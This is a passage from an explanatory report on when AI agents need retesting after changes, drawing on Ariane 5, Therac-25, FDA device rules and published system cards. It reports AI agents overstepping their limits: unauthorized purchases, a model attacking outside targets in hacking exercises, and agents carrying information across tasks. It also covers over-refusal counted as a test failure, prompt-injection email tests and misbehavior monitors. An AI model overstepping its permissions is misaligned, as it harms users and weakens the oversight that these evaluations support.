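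The developer writes an impact analysis report that lists each change and its effect on security. If the changes are minor, the certification body adds the new version to a public list attached to the original certificate. Common Criteria's *Assurance Continuity* (2004) specifies that this is not a new certificate. If the changes are major, a laboratory has to evaluate the product again, but it can reuse earlier work that still applies. The *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance* from IPA, which runs Japan's scheme, covers changes to the product's environment as well as to the product.

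Japan's rules also deal with small changes that add up. According to IPA, a developer who has used the minor route several times must check the latest version against both the previous version and the one the laboratory originally evaluated. Approving a minor change does not extend the certificate's expiry date. A company that edits its agent every week could adopt both rules with little effort.

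A developer has an incentive to call a change minor, because a new evaluation takes time and money. To limit this, the scheme requires the certification body to review the report and restricts what can count as minor. In Japan, a minor change cannot add new functions and must stay within the security functions that the laboratory evaluated. By that standard, the retailer's refund tool would need a new evaluation however short its code was.

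### Ariane 5: the same software on a different flight path

The Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight in June 1996. The cause was software that had worked well on Ariane 4, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

The software was part of the unit that measured the rocket's position and motion. One function aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after liftoff. On Ariane 4, this allowed the countdown to restart quickly if it stopped at the last moment. The function had no purpose on Ariane 5, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would share the same software.

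The function calculated a number related to horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, a format that can't hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit. The software treated the error as a hardware fault and shut down the unit. The backup unit ran identical software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

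A comparison of the old and new code would have found almost nothing to retest, because the software was practically the same. But a premise about the flight path had changed. Engineers had studied seven conversions that could fail and protected four. They left the one that failed unprotected because they believed its value had a large safety margin. This was true for Ariane 4, but they did not record the reason in the code, and outside reviewers could not easily find it in the documents. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it.

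The engineers could have caught the error on the ground by feeding the unit simulated signals for the new flight. They had planned to include the real units in full flight simulations, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. The board accepted the technical arguments for this decision but saw a clear risk in relying on earlier approval or use on Ariane 4. When investigators later ran the real software with the flight's actual path, the failure recurred.

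Two of the board's recommendations would suit agents well. One is to identify every unstated assumption, in the code and in the documents that justify it, about the values the code will receive. The other is to run only the functions needed in flight. A retailer takes a similar risk if it switches off a tool but leaves the tool's description in the prompt, since the model still receives the description.

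### Therac-25: the same fault without the interlocks

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that reused software from earlier models, gave six people massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces two of the overdoses to a fault that the older Therac-20 also had.

Both accidents happened at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, where the machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years without a serious accident. The operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. If an operator made this correction within about eight seconds, one part of the software did not register it, and the machine could switch on the beam with inconsistent settings. The first patient should have received 180 rads. Later simulations suggested he received between 16,500 and 25,000,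 and he died five months later. The operator had become faster at typing with experience, which may be why the fault had not appeared sooner. If so, a change in how people used the machine exposed the fault without any edit to the software.

The fault did no harm on the Therac-20 because separate electrical circuits monitored the beam and prevented it from turning on in an unsafe state. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that fuses blew as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students used the machine. After hearing about the Texas accidents, he found that unusual editing at the keyboard was triggering the same fault.

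The designers of the Therac-25 left out many of those circuits and relied on software checks. In *Medical Devices*, an account of the accidents from her book *Safeware*, Leveson argues that safety belongs to the system in which software runs and not to the software itself. The Therac-20's good record was evidence about the software and the circuits together, so it provided little evidence about the software alone. The manufacturer's safety analysis did not fill this gap, because it left out programming errors. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without giving a reason.

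The Therac-20's blown fuses were blocked failures, like the forbidden tool calls that a permission gate stops. A hospital that counted only injuries would have thought the machine's software was sound, but counting blown fuses would have revealed a problem. Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25*, 30 years after the accidents, that developers still often replace hardware interlocks with software.

### What the method can do for agents

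Change-impact analysis assumes that engineers can trace which parts depend on which, and that code that doesn't run has no effect. Neither assumption holds for text in a shared context, because the model reads all of it at every step. Rothermel and Harrold's method would select every test after an edit to the system prompt, as it does for the new check at the start of their program. Running every test is correct, but the company could have decided to do that without the analysis.

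Their reasoning can still justify skipping some tests of an agent. If every model call in a test conversation would have exactly the same context and technical settings as before, and every tool and gate would behave the same way, the old result still holds, because each possible output is as likely as it was before, even though the output may vary from run to run. A developer could check this by logging the contexts during testing and rebuilding them after a change. The method's third condition is harder to meet for agents than for the averaging program, because an outside provider may run the model and the agent's memory may have grown since the last test.

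Aircraft engineers put barriers between programs to limit how far the effects of a change can spread. The FAA lets airlines edit some software without asking for approval, as long as the edits can't affect safety or the rest of the system. Something outside the editable part has to enforce this separation, and it must hold whatever the airline does. The retailer can meet that standard for its $500 refund limit if the limit sits in a gate that staff who edit the prompt can't change, but not for the claim that its agent rarely gives in to persistent callers. Adding a sentence to the prompt that tells the model to ignore later edits wouldn't create a barrier, because that sentence is only more prompt text, which the model might not follow.

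The rule for settings within a tested range is also hard to apply to language, because a new sentence does not lie between two old ones the way 3 lies between 2 and 4. Even with numbers, the FAA warns that when several adjustable values affect safety together, testing each one through its range is generally not enough. It usually accepts only verified combinations. The experiment in which two helpful prompt edits interfered with each other suggests that prompts need at least as much caution.

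Defenders of the method can reply that much of an agent is ordinary software. Engineers can trace the code in the gate that checks payments, the parser that turns the model's output into a tool call, and the scheduler that decides which task runs next, so change-impact analysis works on these parts as it does on other software. Suppose the retailer's gate has 400 tests and a programmer edits the code that handles payments in pounds. If 35 of the tests run that code, the retailer can rerun those, write new ones for anything the edit added, and skip the other 365. The reply is strong because the retailer's firmest safety claims depend on these parts.

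The reply has a limit, as Ariane 5 illustrates, because a change to the prompt can alter what the model sends to the parser and the gate without touching their code. A parser that always received "60.00" in testing might misread "60,00" or "sixty dollars". Tests of the gate should therefore cover any request a model could send, not just those the current agent sends. If the gate rejects everything in an unexpected format, a new prompt can make the agent less useful but can't get a payment past the payment limit.

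The FAA has a related rule for software tools that developers use on the ground. It accepts a tool whose output varies if the developers can show that every possible variation is correct, unless the tool affects the final program that runs on the aircraft. A retailer could meet a similar test for a refund request with three fixed fields, but not for a free-form reply to an angry customer.

Cho and Gupta's invented invoice-processing case illustrates how much work the analysis can save. It has twelve checks, three each for permissions, reading documents, calculating tax and keeping an audit log. A new version of the tax library rounds numbers differently, so only the three tax checks need repeating, plus perhaps a test of the whole process. If each check takes *k* units of effort, and tracing the dependencies and running any such test take *h* units in total, the analysis saves 12*k* − (3*k*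 + *h*) = 9*k* − *h* units.

The example favors the method because it changes an ordinary library with a complete map of what depends on it. A company that also edits prompts will often do the analysis and then have to repeat all twelve checks anyway. If a share *p* of its changes are as contained as the tax library, the average saving per change is 9*pk* − *h*. With *h* equal to the cost of two checks, the analysis reduces the total cost only if more than about 22% of changes are contained. The company can avoid much of the wasted work by first finding out whether a change alters anything the model reads, and tracing dependencies in detail only if it doesn't.

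## Recertification of medical devices after a change, and the parallel rule in the EU AI Act

Change-impact analysis helps engineers choose which tests to repeat. Makers of medical devices must also decide whether to return to a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), before they sell a changed product. Many devices reach the US market through a 510(k), an application in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device.

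### When a changed device needs a new clearance

Under US regulations, the maker has to submit a new 510(k) if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change to its intended use. The maker can't legally sell the changed version until the FDA clears it. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), explains how to apply this test to software.

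The rule covers changes that "could" have a significant effect, so the maker first assesses the risks of the change. If the assessment finds that a significant effect is possible, the maker must submit, even if the new version then passes every test. If it finds no such effect, the maker runs its usual tests and reconsiders whether to submit if any result is unexpected. Passing the tests can support a decision not to submit, but isn't enough to justify one on its own.

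A maker will probably need a new clearance even if it edits its software to significantly reduce a known risk. This requirement can delay a useful fix, but edits meant to help can also backfire, as some of the security wording in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* did.

Like Japan's scheme for security certificates, the FDA has a rule for small changes that add up. The maker compares each new version of a device with the last one the FDA cleared, rather than the version just before it. Once the changes since clearance together have a significant effect, the maker must file a new submission, even if the latest change is minor.

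The maker applies the test itself and must show its records to an FDA investigator on request. Under UL's terms, the customer reports every product change and UL decides how to respond. The FDA's system costs less to run, but it relies on companies to judge their own changes honestly.

### One small change and one large one

The FDA's guidance turns the legal test into four main questions. The last column gives similar changes to the retailer's agent.

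| Question about the change | If the answer is yes | A similar change to the retailer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Does it only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect? | Keep a record | Patching the server that runs the scaffold |
| Does it only return the device to its cleared specification? | Keep a record | Repairing a bug that had switched off the $500 limit |
| Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, or change a safeguard needed against such harm? | Submit a new 510(k) | Raising the limit from $500 to $2,000 |
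| Could it significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job? | Submit a new 510(k) | Replacing the search that finds help pages |

One of the FDA's examples of a small change is a bug fix to laboratory software that reads barcodes on patients' samples. When a barcode contained an invalid "%", the software dropped the "%" and everything after it, so "12345%678" became "12345" and one patient's results could end up in another's report. The fix only made the software follow its cleared specification, which already stated how to handle invalid characters. The answer to the second question is therefore yes, so the maker records the change and releases it. The bug could have caused serious harm, but the fix is a small change because the FDA had already cleared a design without the bug.

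The large change is to a surgical robot that tracks its movements with two sets of sensors and stops if their readings differ by more than a set threshold. The robot was stopping too often for no reason, so the maker raised the threshold. In its own analysis, the maker found that the instrument's tip would still stay within a safe tolerance. The FDA would require a new 510(k) anyway, because the edit loosens a safeguard against serious injury. The edit might change only a few numbers in the code, whereas replacing the company logo on every screen can change many parts of the program and needs no submission.

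In two of the FDA's other examples, a laboratory analyzer mixes new records with old ones, but the outcomes differ. In the first, the cause is a coding error, and the repair returns the software to its specification. In the second, the written requirement was wrong, so the repair changes the specification and the maker has to go on to the third question.

Developers rarely have a specification that precise for an agent's behavior. If the retailer rewords its prompt because the agent has been too generous, it can't easily show that it has only restored what the certifier approved. It's also hard to answer yes to the first question for a prompt edit. A sentence that warns the agent about hidden instructions on web pages is a security measure, but the model processes it in every conversation, so the retailer can't rule out other effects. The answers to the last two questions depend on what the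 edit could do, and given how much one sentence mattered in *History Anchors*, many prompt edits could do a lot. If applied literally, the FDA's test would send most prompt edits back to the certifier, much as Gringras's advice would.

The FDA also considers software failures systematic, so traditional statistics can't give their probability. If a maker can't estimate how likely harm is, it should judge the risk by severity alone. An agent's failures vary from run to run, so the retailer can estimate how often they happen, but only for a configuration it has tested. If the retailer judged an untested edit by severity, it would have to assume that the agent might pay any refund the gate allows.

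### What the recall figures show

The FDA has some evidence that later changes deserve this attention. Its *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) reports an analysis of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998. Software failures caused 242 of them, and in 192 of those (79%), the maker had introduced the defect by changing the software after its first release.

These figures don't give the risk of an average change, because the FDA did not report how many changes caused no recall. Software that stays in use for ten years may go through dozens of revisions, so most defects could come from revisions even if each revision was fairly safe. Still, relying on the original validation alone would have given no protection against the defects behind those 192 recalls.

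Later figures are less informative. *What's Behind Medtech's Recall Epidemic*, an article in the trade magazine MD+DI, cites a consultancy's finding that recalls linked to poor control of software changes rose by 214% between 2010 and 2015. Without the underlying counts, that could mean a handful of extra recalls or hundreds.

### Approving changes in advance

If a maker expects to retrain a device regularly, filing a new submission for every improvement would be slow. The FDA therefore lets makers include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in the original application. The agency's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, explain how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assess their impact. Once the FDA has authorized the device with its plan, the maker can carry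 out the listed modifications without new submissions.

The table shows what the three parts might contain for the retailer's agent and for a hypothetical device that looks for bleeding on brain scans.

| Part of the plan | Brain-scan device | Retailer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Modifications | Retrain the model on images from two named scanners | Add help pages about delivery times, in a fixed format |
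| Method and pass mark | Detect at least 95% of bleeds, with at most 10% false alarms, on each type of scanner | Agree to no forbidden refund in 3,000 simulated conversations |
| Impact assessment | The device might get worse on older scanners, so test those separately | A page might seem to promise money for late parcels, so include callers who demand it |

If a retrained version of the scan device detects only 93% of bleeds, the maker can't release it under the plan. The plan also doesn't cover extending the device to look for tumors, so the maker would have to use the ordinary test for changes. The retailer's April refund tool would have been outside its plan too, unless someone had described the tool and its tests in March.

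*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, includes a description of a PCCP that its writer once gave to an FDA committee: "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". The comparison fits because the regulator examines the test before anyone knows which version will have to pass it. This makes it harder for a maker to choose an easy test after seeing the results.

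A maker that tests many versions can still pass by luck. Suppose a version that falls just short of the standard has a 5% chance of passing. If the maker tries ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A maker that changes its agent every week would make ten attempts in under three months. Its plan should limit the number of attempts or set a stricter pass mark for each one.

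The first predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorized them and the FDA issued guidance, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Regulators of AI agents could likewise approve a few narrow plans before writing general rules.

The European Union's AI Act has a parallel rule for a "substantial modification", with an exception for changes determined in advance. Like a PCCP, the exception can help a company only with changes it can describe beforehand, so it would do little for a developer that decides each week what to change next.

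### The FDA's questions about generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use language models and other generative AI. The agency says on its website that the paper is not draft or final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The paper leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

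Under the approach the FDA is considering, a maker would test the finished device as configured for real use, not just its foundation model (a general-purpose model, often from another company, that developers build products on). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, benchmark results for the model alone would probably not be enough, because prompts, retrieval, guardrails and the user interface also affect how the device performs. The experiments on agents similarly found that the same model behaved very differently in different surrounding systems.

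The paper's approach borrows from how doctors qualify, since a device can't be tested on every question a user might type, just as a doctor isn't tested on every patient they might meet. The FDA therefore proposes ten kinds of benchmark test, which Innolitics lists. Several would suit the retailer's agent. One checks whether a device stays within its role when users try to manipulate it or a conversation runs long, and it counts excessive refusal as a failure. Another repeats and rewords questions to see whether the answers stay the same. A test for agents checks whether the device notices tool errors and stops to involve a person before doing something irreversible.

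Makers would then check the device in conditions closer to real use. One method is shadow deployment, in which the device works on live cases but nobody acts on its output. The retailer could similarly let its April agent draft decisions on real complaints while a clerk handles the customers. This would be safe, but it wouldn't test how the agent responds when a customer argues with it, which is where the instruction to settle quickly might do the most harm.

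After a change to the model or the device's setup, the maker could rerun the benchmarks against the original pass marks. The FDA has not decided how much approval such a change should need. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options ranging from keeping internal records to getting FDA authorization before release, with predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) as one possible route for expected changes.

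The FDA has little experience with foundation models in medical devices. By May 2026, only two summaries of 510(k) decisions mentioned a "foundation model", according to Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD*, and both concerned software that analyzes scans. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, but Innolitics describes the December 2025 clearance of UpDoc's narrow language-model device, which works under a clinician's supervision. The two reports could both be right if UpDoc had not yet started selling the device.

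According to Innolitics, UpDoc's device holds a conversation with the user, but a fixed protocol inside it determines the result. This is similar to a customer-service agent that uses ordinary code to decide refunds. Changing the prompt or model could still cause the agent to misunderstand a customer and pass the wrong facts to the code, but it couldn't change the refund rules.

### When a supplier changes the model

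Makers of generative AI devices often rent a model from another company, which can update it without asking them. After an update, the certification may cover a model that is no longer in use. Under the FDA's 2002 guidance, the maker is still responsible for off-the-shelf software in its device. The August paper asks how makers should detect and evaluate a supplier's updates, and mentions contracts and technical controls as possible tools.

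Innolitics recommends negotiating now for a contract that requires the supplier to keep one version available and to give notice before retiring it. In October 2024, it also proposed a technical control to the FDA, which was to rerun a performance test every night.

How well a nightly test works depends on how rare the failures are. Suppose the retailer's agent fails in 0.1% of test conversations, the runs are independent, and the retailer runs 200 each night. If it treated any single failure as a warning, it would get a false alarm on about 18% of nights. Adding up a week of results works better, since 1,400 conversations produce an average of 1.4 failures. An alarm set at six failures a week would go off in only about 0.3% of weeks when nothing has changed. If an update raised the failure rate tenfold, to an average of 14 failures a week, the alarm would go off in more than 99% of weeks.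 If the update only doubled the failure rate, the alarm would go off in about one week in 15.

Nightly tests are therefore a reasonable defense against a new model that behaves badly, but they are likely to miss one that is only slightly worse. The retailer would do better to get the exact model version from the supplier and keep running the tests to check whether the supplier is reporting it correctly.

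The FDA also raises the idea of a voluntary master file for foundation models. A model's developer would give the agency confidential information about it, and device makers could, with permission, refer to the file in their own applications. According to Innolitics, the file might cover the model's design, the origin of its training data, known failures in health care, and commitments to give notice of updates. This could help device makers who, as an FDA advisory committee had already noted, may struggle to supply details such as error rates when another company owns the model.

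A master file would not amount to approval of the model for any particular use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and each maker would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective. For agents, the commitment to give notice would probably be the most useful part. The retailer could use the notices to keep checking the premise "same model", but not to check its own prompt or tools. The FDA recognizes that model developers have little incentive to disclose so much, so few may join a voluntary scheme.

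An AI device's performance can change even when its model version stays the same. Lenz (2026) observes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's current quality rules call for new checks when a maker changes a device's design, but a generative AI device can get worse without any such change. For example, patients might start asking different questions. An agent can also get worse as its memory grows, and a rule that applies only to deliberate edits would miss that decline.

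### More monitoring in exchange for less evidence

The most contested question in the FDA's paper is whether the agency could accept more uncertainty about a device before approval if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The maker might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for gradual declines in performance.

Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study done months before launch tests one version on one group of patients, and that monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. It also argues that the cost of early studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Innolitics sells testing and regulatory services to these companies, and it proposed much the same trade to the FDA in 2024. Its point about testing one version still holds for agents, since a configuration tested in March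 may be out of date by April.

Lenz doubts that the FDA would follow through. The agency suggested in earlier guidance that evidence gathered after release could fill some gaps, but in her experience it has been reluctant to accept such evidence.

Monitoring is also slow to catch rare failures when reviewers read only a sample of conversations. Suppose the retailer's agent handles 1,000 conversations a day and gives out another customer's address in one of them. Reviewers who read 1% of conversations will find one such leak about every 100 days on average, after about 100 leaks. An automatic check of every conversation would find the leak sooner, but the address would already have reached the wrong person. Relying on monitoring makes more sense for mistakes that are easy to detect and reverse, such as a $60 store credit that the retailer can cancel the next day.

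The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a society of regulatory professionals, reports more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. Patients, health care providers and device companies all took part, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

Some of the disagreement is about what to test. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, objects to judging a device's general "competency" and proposes testing specific tasks under defined conditions, such as gathering information from a patient or recognizing when someone needs urgent care. It also warns that sharp lines between risk categories would encourage companies to base their designs on those lines rather than on the actual risks. It wants the FDA to develop the standards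 with industry and standards bodies.

Tests of specific tasks are easy to repeat after a change because they have clear pass marks. But a retailer that tested only whether its agent looks up orders and pays refunds correctly could miss other effects, such as the drop in refusals that Takehi and colleagues found when they added image tools. The retailer also needs general tests, which it should repeat after any change to what the model reads.

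Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that commenters representing health care providers want the companies that make these devices to be responsible for their safety and performance. These groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. That is fair as long as the maker controls the configuration. If a hospital rewrites the system prompt or connects its own document collection, the maker's tests no longer cover what patients use, and the hospital may be the only one that knows about the change. The same applies to a retailer that buys a certified agent and then adds its own tools.

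### Which agent changes could a plan cover?

A PCCP works best for an agent when the developer can list the changes and state in advance what would count as a failure. The retailer could list refund limits of $100, $200 and $500, with a test of the payment gate at each. It could also list a new version of the order-lookup tool that returns the same fields as before. For prompt edits, it could write four alternative instructions in advance, test the agent with each, and later switch between them. It couldn't treat a fifth instruction as covered just because the wording was similar.

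Tools are harder to test because they can be combined. Ten optional tools make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets, and testing each set with 3,000 conversations would take about three million conversations. The retailer could instead test only the five sets it expects to need, which would take 15,000.

A developer could not sensibly ask for approval to add any future tool that "passes testing", because the right test depends on what the tool does. A refund tool has to be tested for forbidden payments, and an email tool for leaked addresses. Until the developer knows which tool it will add, it can't write the specific test, and the regulator would have little to review.

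An advance-approval plan could avoid naming each tool by strictly limiting what the tools can do. For instance, it might allow any tool that only reads the retailer's public product catalog, with software outside the model enforcing the restriction. This would support claims about what the agent can't do, since no such tool could issue a refund or send an email. The support is weaker for claims about what the agent tends to do, because each tool's description and results still enter the model's context, where they can affect its behavior. The plan would therefore have to require new refusal and refund tests for each added tool, which is less work than a new certification but still substantial.

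A plan can cover peer agents only if the interface with them is narrow, like the fixed list of parcel statuses suggested earlier. The retailer can't list future versions of the courier's agent, because another company decides how it will change.

The pass marks can be as hard to write as the list of changes. Lenz complains that the FDA's paper does not explain how makers should set design requirements for devices whose outputs vary, although the pass marks have to come from those requirements. The retailer could easily write a pass mark for "never agrees to a forbidden refund", because a program can check that against the order database. A pass mark for "treats angry customers fairly" would be much harder to write, because two careful reviewers might disagree about the same conversation. Before getting a plan approved for changes that affect that claim, the retailer and its certifier would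 have to agree on what fair treatment means and who judges it.

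## What model cards and system cards record about the tested configuration

A retailer that rents its model can't rerun the tests the model's developer ran before release. Unless it gets confidential details through a contract or something like the FDA's proposed master file, it has to rely on what the developer publishes, mostly in model cards and system cards. To use a published result as evidence about its own agent, the retailer needs to know which system prompt, tools and safeguards the developer used in the test.

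### From two pages to two hundred

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page record with each trained model they release, to discourage people from using models for unsuitable purposes. It cited as a precedent the datasheets for electronic components, which give a component's performance under different test conditions.

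The proposed model card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The model details include the version and how it differs from earlier ones, so that users can match known bugs to the right version. The section on intended use also lists unsuitable uses, such as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", a condition users can check by counting tokens.

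Mitchell and colleagues wrote two sample cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments. Each model takes one input and returns a score, so a short card can cover most of what matters. A language model in an agent has far more around it, and the cards have grown longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. The two names refer to the same weights with different safeguards, and each section specifies which version Anthropic tested.

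According to Gringras, the safety benchmarks in model cards come from direct calls to the model. Some still do, including Anthropic's run of the BBQ bias questions, which used no system prompt. But Anthropic and OpenAI now also publish results from tests in which the model acts as an agent.

### What two cards disclose about their agent tests

In one test, Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 inside Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and gave the model 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 permitted ones. The model refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the permitted ones.

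OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests that are closer to everyday work. In the first, the model used workplace software under ambiguous instructions, and OpenAI counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorized purchases. In the second, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and had the new model write the final turn of each. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of them, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

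In the table, "not stated" means that the description of the test doesn't include the detail.

| Detail | Claude Code requests (Anthropic) | Workplace tasks (OpenAI) | Codex replay (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Claude Code's default | With and without a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation | The prompt that goes with Codex |
| Scaffold | Claude Code, version not stated | Designed for ChatGPT Work | The production version of Codex, number not stated |
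| Tools | Claude Code's standard set | Email, messaging, browser, project management and sales software | Another model simulates the results and can run code in a rebuilt workspace |
| Memory | Not stated | Not stated | The earlier conversation, unchanged |
| Token budget | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Attempts | 10 per request | Not stated | One per task |
| Safeguards | Production safeguards off | Not stated | Not stated |

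Deployers learn the most from pairs of results that differ in one part of the configuration. In OpenAI's workplace test, adding the confirmation policy cut the rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Astra's rate of unauthorized transactions fell more, from 6.8% to 4.3%. Users of OpenAI's own products get this policy by default. A retailer that writes its own system prompt can't assume its agent has the same protection, so the higher figures, measured without the policy, are a better starting point for its refund tool.

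Anthropic's card also reports results with and without a system prompt. On requests that could encourage disordered eating, Fable 5.1 gave a harmful response about once in 23 times without a system prompt, and about once in 175 times on claude.ai, where Anthropic supplies one. Neither rate applies directly to an agent with a different system prompt. Anthropic ran its agent safety tests on claude.ai with a "near-final" version of its prompt, so customers might have received a slightly different version.

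The Astra card includes another pair of results from the UK AI Security Institute, which gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Reporting only the second result would give a much better impression of the model than reporting only the first.

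Some configurations include more than one model. In Anthropic's tests of hidden instructions, a classifier could block a request to Fable 5.1 and send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead. The result describes the classifier and both models together, so a retailer whose agent handled blocked requests differently couldn't apply it directly to that agent. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) noted that a service offered to developers as a single interface may combine many models. A model's name also doesn't show how many agents are running. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), developers can deploy that model in two modes, only one of which is single-agent.

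### What a deployer still can't find

The retailer would ideally have the full text the model received in each test, including the system prompt and tool descriptions, to compare with what its own agent receives. It would also need the scaffold's version, the time and token limits, and the contents of any memory. Without these, many of the premises behind a published result stay "unknown", which blocks the transfer under Cho and Gupta's rule.

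OpenAI updated the scaffold of Codex alongside the release of Astra to make computer use faster. Because the system card gives no version number for the "production Codex harness", the phrase could refer to the program before or after that update.

Developers have some good reasons to withhold details. OpenAI keeps an internal report on its safeguards that includes information attackers could use, and publishes only a summary. Mitchell and colleagues also accepted that companies would keep some information private. But security is a weak reason to leave out a version number or a token budget, since neither would help an attacker much.

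Developers can also use a card to disclose what their tests missed. OpenAI acknowledges that its measurements of communication between agents don't cover agents working for the same user in the same copy of Codex, although it noticed such agents contacting one another in internal use. A company planning to run several agents together then knows that it has to run its own tests of how they communicate.

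Comparisons between developers can miss these details because they count disclosures by model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what seven developers had published about dangerous-capability tests, using one model from each. On biological and chemical risks, it rated Anthropic's disclosures for Claude 4 Opus as highly detailed and found none for DeepSeek R1. Although these models are now old, any comparison with one entry per model still can't show how results differ between an agent with a refund tool and one without.

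Developers have some commercial reason to write cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed 32,000 cards and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded the models. But Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a card, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations (Fortune, 2025). A spokesperson described the card as "forthcoming". By October 2026 Google was publishing much longer documents, such as the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which has sections on safeguards, outside testing and loss of control. Google DeepMind puts full results in its safety reports and summarizes them in its model cards, so a deployer should read both.

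### A new agent built on a tested model

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card about "dots", agents that run continuously. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, handles recurring work, follows up by email or text message, and often delegates to other agents. OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra as the model but changed nearly everything around it, and the appendix records how the company decided which evidence to reuse.

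| Evidence | What OpenAI did for dots | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Kept Astra's classifications | High in biology and chemistry, Critical in cybersecurity |
| Working around warnings | Repeated the test with time budgets from four minutes to a simulated year | 15.0% to 17.2% of runs, against 17.4% at the maximum reasoning budget |
| Workplace tasks | Ran a harder version in the scaffolds for dots and Codex | Similar rates of severe misbehavior, 0.84% for dots |
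| Blocking of high-risk hacking requests | Compared the safeguards in both scaffolds | 87.5% blocked with dots, 85% with Codex |
| Hostile emails | Wrote a new test with 100 runs of 500 emails each | No successful attacks |
| Keeping tasks separate | Wrote a new test | Violations in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between, 19.7% with ten |

Keeping the cybersecurity classification seems reasonable. A better scaffold can make a model more capable, but OpenAI already treats this model as having reached the Critical level. The biology and chemistry classification is less certain, because an agent that works for days might do more than the same model in a short session. For both classifications, the appendix refers readers to Astra's earlier tests.

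In the workplace comparison, dots differed from Codex in its scaffold, its confirmation policy, and the higher priority its scaffold gave that policy. The similar totals are good evidence about dots as launched, but they don't show that the scaffold makes no difference, because a stricter policy could have hidden a harmful effect of the scaffold. If OpenAI later relaxed the policy, it would need to run the test again.

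The email test included 16,600 attacks, but they were grouped into 100 runs of 500 emails, with 166 attacks in each, so their outcomes aren't independent. No attack succeeded in any run, which rules out only failure rates above about 3% per run. OpenAI also let an attacking model refine single emails using feedback from earlier attempts, and none of its 2,638 attempts succeeded.

The last test in the table found a problem that tests of single tasks would have missed. The agent completed one task, then five or ten related ones, then a final task, and its permissions often changed between tasks without the user announcing it. OpenAI found moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, but no severe breaches. The violation rate roughly doubled with the number of tasks, so results from short sessions are weak evidence about an agent that runs for weeks.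 The retailer would have the same problem if it let one session handle many customers in a row.

Human testers found other weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy in response and retested selected scenarios. The retests show that the fixes worked in those scenarios, but the policy change could have affected scenarios that OpenAI did not retest.

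### When developers promise to test again

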